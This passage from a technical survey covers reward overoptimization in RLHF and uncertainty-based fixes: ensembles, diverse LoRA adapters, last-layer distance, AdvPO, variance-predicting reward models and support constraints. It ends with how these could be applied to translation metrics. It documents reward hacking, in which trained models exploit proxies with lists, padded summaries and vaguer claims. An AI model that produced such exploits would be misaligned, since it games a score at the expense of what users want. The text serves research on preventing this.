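However, heads on top of a fixed network can't differ much from one another. Training each one on preferences amounts to logistic regression, which has no separate local optima, so heads trained long enough on the same data should give nearly the same rankings, even from different random starting weights. Their disagreement may then reflect unfinished training more than missing knowledge. The heads used by Ahmed and colleagues avoid part of this problem because training also changes the shared network, but they still share all of its blind spots.

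### Tests with larger models

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, obtained less favourable results for ensembles. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, using proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold scorer with 8 billion. Their baselines included the worst-case and variance-penalized scores of four proxies. Most baselines still overoptimized. Their own method, which penalizes words that would be improbable in the proxy's training data, achieved the highest gold scores.

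Dai and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of unfamiliar responses during training. When all the words in a response were plausible under the training data, the proxy agreed with the gold scorer on 75.9% of comparisons. For other responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. They argue that the members of an ensemble often overrate such responses together.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiments, where conservative scores eliminated overoptimization in PPO only when combined with a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate baseline, so they may not have tested the combination that had worked best. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

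Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also used the variance-penalized ensemble as a baseline when training Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to summarize and follow instructions. Their method uses a single reward model and gives less weight to responses when a small change in that model could reverse the direction of the training update. It had the highest win rate according to the gold scorer in most settings. An ensemble penalty is therefore no longer the strongest known method in this kind of experiment, and it is one of the more compute-intensive ones.

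The largest gold scorer so far has 70 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used it to generate up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They didn't test ensembles, but their theory suggests a limit on what any penalty can achieve. In a simplified model where the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best possible gain grows roughly with

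$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ \text{KL}\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons. This form fitted their experiments closely.

The theoretical limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons. An ensemble trained on the same data can come closer to the limit or prevent a decline after the peak, but it cannot raise the limit. Collecting more comparisons can raise it, but only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which increases the possible gain by only about 40%.

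### What a gold scorer leaves out

A gold scorer can itself reward the wrong things. If it prefers long or confident answers, so will proxies trained on its preferences, and a search that exploits this will raise both scores. The experiment then records an improvement where a person would see overoptimization. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that its setup has no difference between labels and human intentions. They add that reward models may resemble each other too closely for the results to carry over to people. This especially concerns the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, where the proxy and gold scorer both came from the OPT family of language models.

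Sample answers from Coste and colleagues illustrate the difference between a better gold score and a correct answer. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the model trained with PPO against a single proxy wrote a long text that repeatedly described the airport as a major hub. The answers obtained with the conservative scores were more coherent and named the same airport, Seattle-Tacoma, but they disagreed on its distance, giving 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles.

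All of these gold-scorer experiments use models as judges in their main comparisons. Dai and colleagues added a test in which a language model imitated human behaviour, and they call for further validation in real-world settings because human preferences vary more than a model's.

Random label noise is also an easier problem than real human error. Reversing 25% of the labels at random doesn't favour any kind of response, and a response that the gold scorer always prefers still wins 75% of the time. A network can fit the reversed labels only by memorizing individual examples. Networks with different seeds probably do this somewhat differently, so their disagreement can reveal the resulting errors. But if raters consistently preferred longer answers, all five networks could learn this preference and agree closely.

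Finally, preference training doesn't produce absolute ratings. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response *y* to response *y*′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

A reward model's fit to the data depends only on the difference between its rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards for all responses to a prompt therefore doesn't change the fit, and this constant may differ between members of an ensemble.

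Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but can distort a conservative score. Suppose two reward models give response A scores of 0.7 and 0.3 and response B scores of 0.3 and 0.7. The two responses have the same mean, variance and minimum, so a score based on any of these ranks them equally. Now suppose we add 1 to both of the first model's scores and subtract 1 from both of the second's. A's scores become 1.7 and −0.7, and B's become 1.3 and −0.3. The means are still equal, but the variance is 1.44 for A and 0.64 for B. Both the variance-penalized and the worst-case score are now better for B, only because of the arbitrary constants. With larger constants, the worst-case score equals the score from the model with the lowest constant, and the benefit of the ensemble disappears.

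Subtracting each model's average score over a prompt's responses removes the constants. Afrin and Shihab warn that putting the judges on a common overall scale is not enough, because the constants can differ from prompt to prompt. Translation metrics trained on direct assessments or MQM don't have these arbitrary constants, since each rating fixes the level of the score as well as the differences. An ensemble of COMET models could therefore give a more meaningful σ than an ensemble of reward models of the same size.

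## Shared errors in ensembles and other ways to estimate reward uncertainty

The main objection to ensemble penalties is that reward models built on the same pretrained model and trained on the same preferences can share errors, which their disagreement doesn't reveal.

### Varying the pretrained model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. A fine-tuning ensemble, like those of Coste and colleagues, consists of five reward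 models built on the same pretrained model. A pretraining ensemble consists of five reward models, each built on a different pretrained model.

Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human preferences. The third rewarded news summaries for being faithful to the article, using models trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out human preferences. The largest ones for Reddit summaries, for example, had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models built on the same pretrained model scored the picks 2.63 on average, and those built on other pretrained models scored them 2.35. Measured against a fine-tuning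 ensemble, the picks were therefore overrated by 0.25, less than half the 0.53 measured against models with other pretrained bases. The true overrating is probably larger than 0.53, because all the models were trained on the same preferences.

Preference-trained rewards contain arbitrary constants, so before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. They then compared the mean, the median, the worst-case score, and the mean minus one standard deviation, which is the lower confidence bound (LCB) with λ = 1. The judge was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preferences. The table gives the share of prompts for which the judge rated the selected response above one from the initial model. The search covered 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

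| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, LCB | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
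| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Pretraining ensembles did best throughout. Subtracting σ helped in only three of the twelve comparisons, all for summaries with the smaller reward models, and never by more than one point. So in best-of-n, more varied ensemble members improve the average, and the penalty helps little or hurts slightly.

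### Exploits that every member rewards

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles failed in some settings. The next table shows the judge's average score for dialogue responses after training against the smallest reward models. A lower KL weight lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, LCB | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, LCB |
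|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

All the scores fall at the lowest KL weight. The pretraining ensemble's mean falls the least, and subtracting σ from it makes the result worse, although the same penalty helps the fine-tuning ensemble a little. With larger reward models, the decline mostly disappeared according to the T5 judge. But Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2 as a judge, which had not been trained on these preferences, and found more overoptimization than with T5. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models evidently shares some of their errors.

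They then identified five exploits that survived in the outputs of models trained against a pretraining ensemble. About half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries and the longest passage they copied from the post both doubled in length. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes few specific claims is rarely unfaithful. Training against individual members of the ensemble produced the same kinds of change.

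Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. Human raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the models learned this preference and applied it to lengths far beyond those in the data. Suppose five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra hundred words, while true quality stays the same. Each extra hundred words then adds 1 to the error of the mean but only 0.07 to σ. Although σ rises as the exploitation gets worse, the LCB rises too unless λ exceeds about 14. σ is therefore useful only if it grows fast enough to offset the error.

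They suggest that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness, because it doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. This fits the translation results in which dropout gave COMET a lower σ on unfamiliar talks than on news.

### Why this differs from the gold-scorer results

Coste and colleagues found that combining a conservative score with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues got less favourable results. Their use of pretraining ensembles can't explain this, since those ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles, so other differences in design are probably responsible.

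The source of the labels seems to matter most. Human preferences can teach every ensemble member the same bias, but randomly reversing a gold scorer's labels, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for longer, running 20,000 steps at each KL weight, roughly to convergence, while most of the earlier runs stopped after 3,000. Step counts are only a rough guide to how far a model moves, because batch sizes and learning rates affect the size of each step, but longer training gives shared errors more time to accumulate. A gold scorer with the same biases would also have missed the exploits.

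A penalty might do better than the analysis of surviving exploits suggests, because that analysis used the ensemble mean, which Coste and colleagues had also found to be weaker than a conservative score in reinforcement learning. The analysis shows that averaging doesn't remove these exploits. The members' similar behaviour suggests that a penalty wouldn't remove them either, and the weak results for the LCB in the tables support this inference.

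### Small adapters trained to differ

If members are too similar, one solution is to train them to differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it, so member *n* of the ensemble uses

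$$W_n = W_0 + B_nA_n,$$

where $A_n$ has only a few rows and $B_n$ only a few columns. The five adapters for a 7-billion-parameter reward model amounted to 1.25% of its parameters.

Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters gave a poor σ, probably because they were too much alike. They therefore stacked the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_5$ into one matrix *A* and added a term to the training loss that favours a large value of

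$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is larger when the rows point in different directions. For two adapters with one row each, it is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular and equally long.

The effect on ordinary test data was small. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 72.0% for diverse ones. With a model of about 330 million parameters, both kinds of adapter reached 69.7%. The calibration errors were all between 0.48 and 0.52, much worse than the error of about 0.2 that, by the definition used, would result from giving every comparison a probability of 50%.

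Their test on optimized responses is more relevant. They trained a language model on Reddit summaries and tracked σ as the model's KL divergence from the original model grew. With ordinary adapters, σ rose quickly up to a divergence of 50, so it was of little use for telling good summaries from the overoptimized ones at divergences of 50 to 100. With diverse adapters, σ rose gradually over the whole range.

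They then subtracted a multiple of σ from the reward. Over four random seeds, training against the ensemble mean led to clear overoptimization, and the penalty eliminated it. Both runs used diverse adapters, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect. However, a gold scorer supplied the preferences for this task, so the result provides little evidence about biases in human preferences. The diversity term makes the adapters' weights differ, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors differ. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative for good responses that are only slightly unusual.

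### Distance from the training data

Ensembles use disagreement between their members to estimate how unfamiliar an input is. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) measures unfamiliarity more directly, with a single reward model. The model's last layer computes the reward by multiplying an embedding *e*, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, by learned weights $\hat\phi$. The preference data determines these weights well only for the kinds of embedding it contains.

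They summarize the *N* training responses in the matrix

$$M = \kappa I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_ie_i^\top,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and κ a small constant. The confidence region contains all weights φ that satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)} \le b.$$

The number *b* sets the size of the region. Within it, the reward for a response with embedding *e* can differ from the prediction by at most

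$$U(e) = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}.$$

Suppose embeddings have two components, κ is 1, and the data contains 99 responses with the embedding (1, 0). *M* then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so *U* is 0.1*b* for another response with that embedding and *b* for one with the embedding (0, 1). The formula has the same form as the penalty that Jin and colleagues proved sufficient for linear problems. The proof for reward models assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an extra constant in the bound, so *U* is better treated as a measure of unfamiliarity than as a guaranteed limit on the error.

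Zhang and colleagues tested whether *U* rises on exploited outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against a reward model of the same size, collected responses every ten steps, and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold scorer. *U* rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, for both dialogue and Reddit summaries. For summaries, the σ of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently with the gap, and using five didn't help.

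Their training method, AdvPO, doesn't subtract *U* from each response's reward. It looks for the single set of weights in the confidence region that is worst for the language model as a whole. Let *g* be the average embedding of the model's responses minus the average embedding of some acceptable reference responses. AdvPO then maximizes

$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

minus the usual KL penalty. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response. If half the responses have the embedding (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), each gets a penalty of *b* on its own. But any error in the weights that overrates one half underrates the other equally, so their average needs no penalty.

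For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and judged the results with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the method named first, and the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| *U* subtracted per response, against no uncertainty penalty | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
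| *U* subtracted per response, against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO against no uncertainty penalty | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against *U* subtracted per response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO against ensemble penalty | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO against adapter ensembles | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO against ordinary training with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |

The first row is the closest to a direct test of an uncertainty penalty with people involved in the judging, and the penalty does better on both tasks. The dialogue percentages are all multiples of 0.5, so there were probably about 200 comparisons, with 67 wins and 54 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result for summaries is stronger. Much of AdvPO's 57-point lead there comes from the reference responses, since it shrinks to 16 points when ordinary training uses them too.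 The ensemble penalty was also at a disadvantage because its three reward models were less than half the size of the single one.

*U* can also be small when the reward model has learned raters' mistakes. Raters' preferences affect the weights and the embeddings, but *M* contains no information on whether their judgments were sound. If raters consistently favour long summaries, moderately long ones have familiar embeddings and a small *U*, however much the reward model overrates them. A much longer summary might get a larger *U*, but only if its embedding differs enough from those in the data.

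### Reward models that predict their own variance

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind heteroscedastic COMET to reward models. Its 8-billion-parameter model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and combines the attributes into one reward. The model learns from human ratings of those attributes instead of choices between responses. An ensemble of three such models also estimates epistemic uncertainty as the largest difference between any two members' rewards.

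They tried two training losses. One maximizes the probability of the ratings, as heteroscedastic regression does. The other draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating *R*. On average, this second loss equals

$$(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2,$$

so training pushes σ towards zero, whatever the size of the error. It produced the more accurate reward model, with 92.9% against 91.7% on the RewardBench test, but Lou and colleagues used the other loss wherever they needed the uncertainty. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy could thus end up with a worse σ.

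Numerical calculations, which are difficult for language models, served as the unfamiliar inputs. Both the predicted variance and the disagreement within the ensemble were clearly higher on these inputs than on ordinary data. The calculations are a weak substitute for responses that exploit a reward model's errors, because an optimizer selects for high scores and the calculations are merely hard.

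The training results are more encouraging. Lou and colleagues penalized only responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained model beat the initial one in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave higher win rates, and 50, the most lenient, gave the highest. In another experiment, they trained on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked. Training on all the pairs made the language model worse, but training on only the least uncertain half made it better than a model trained with the recommended reward model. Neither experiment had a control that discarded or penalized responses at random, so part of the benefit may come from weaker optimization.

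*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measures the variance in the scores that ten reward models, trained independently with identical settings, gave the same response. It recommends making a response less probable if its estimated reward is high but unreliable. In a comparison in the related paper *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the chance of ending up with a worse model than the initial one was 39% when the variance was ignored and 0.15% when it was used. Such a reduction depends on the variance capturing the actual errors.

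*RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a common framework for comparing reward models that output upper and lower bounds. Bounds on the rewards of two responses imply bounds on the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If response A's reward lies between 1 and 2 and B's between 0 and 1.5, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability of preferring A between 38% and 88%. Under the framework, bounds should be well calibrated against true preference probabilities. As with conformal intervals, bounds that are well calibrated on typical responses may still be poor on the ones an optimizer selects.

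### Keeping responses within the training data

Dai and colleagues, whose experiments gave ensemble penalties poor results, replace the uncertainty estimate with a yes-or-no test of whether each word is plausible under the reward model's training data. Their reward model keeps the part of the original language model that predicts the next word, and they train it on the preference data both to score responses and to predict their next words. Training on both tasks had almost no effect on the accuracy of its scores.

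Reinforcement learning usually estimates a value for each possible next word, meaning the total reward that the model can expect after choosing it. Behavior-supported regularization changes this estimate *Q* for a word *a* after the text *s*:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here β is the predicted probability of the word in the reward training data and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A neural network almost never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so a real system needs a cutoff.

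An ensemble penalty lowers the reward for a whole response, while this rule targets the word where the response becomes unfamiliar. The rule also leaves the values of supported words unchanged once the language model stops using unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their method steadily improves the model until it is the best one that uses only supported words. An ensemble penalty has no such guarantee and can lower the scores of good, familiar responses.

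In the experiments, the number of unsupported words rose sharply when the other methods overoptimized, but stayed low with behavior-supported training. Behavior-supported training also avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could, because it lets the model move anywhere the reward model has data.

The method does little about the reward model's many errors on familiar responses. Lists and long summaries consist of ordinary words, so these exploits, which persisted with the pretraining ensembles, might persist with this method too. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the reward model can score reliably.

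### Which methods could work for translation metrics

All of these methods could in principle work with COMET, but they need different data, and some suit reranking better than others.

| Method | Data needed for a translation metric | Suitable for reranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Members with different pretrained models | The existing human ratings | Yes |
| Diverse adapters | The existing human ratings | Yes |
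| Distance in the last layer, *U* | Sources and translations from the metric's training set, and a few held-out ratings to choose λ | Yes |
| AdvPO | The same, plus reference translations | No, only training |
| Predicted variance | Human ratings, preferably several per translation | Yes |
| Support in the training data | Sources and translations from the metric's training set, without ratings | Yes, as a filter |

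Developers can build an ensemble from different pretrained models without pretraining any from scratch, because several multilingual language models already exist. Developers could also combine finished metrics such as COMET and MetricX after putting their scores on a common scale. Kovacs and colleagues successfully combined metrics by rank averaging, but their method didn't penalize disagreement.

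*U* looks the easiest to add. It requires one pass per candidate, and a developer can compute *M* from the metric's training translations without collecting new ratings. Its mathematics also suits a metric trained on ratings better than a reward model trained on preferences, because ratings leave no arbitrary constants in the scores. But candidates for the same sentence may have such similar embeddings that *U* hardly differs between them. For example, if COMET represents 1970 and 1980 almost identically, *U* will be almost the same for a correct year and a wrong one.

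A support test might catch the wrong year. For translation, the word predictor would also take the source as input, so if the source has 1970, the predictor should give 1980 a low probability. The test should also reject the hotel sentence that BLEURT overrated, since its words are improbable given almost any source. The test resembles the log-probability term that limited the exploitation of BLEURT in MBR decoding, except that the probabilities would come from the metric's training data instead of the translation model. However, it would also penalize free translations, since they contain improbable words too.

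Developers could try these methods on known exploits before paying for new ratings. With each method, they could compute the uncertainty of the hotel sentence, translations with altered numbers, and output in the wrong language, and compare it with the uncertainty of a correct translation of the same source. They should also compare the scores, because even if the exploit has higher uncertainty, the method fails if the λ needed to reject it is so large that good translations are rejected too.
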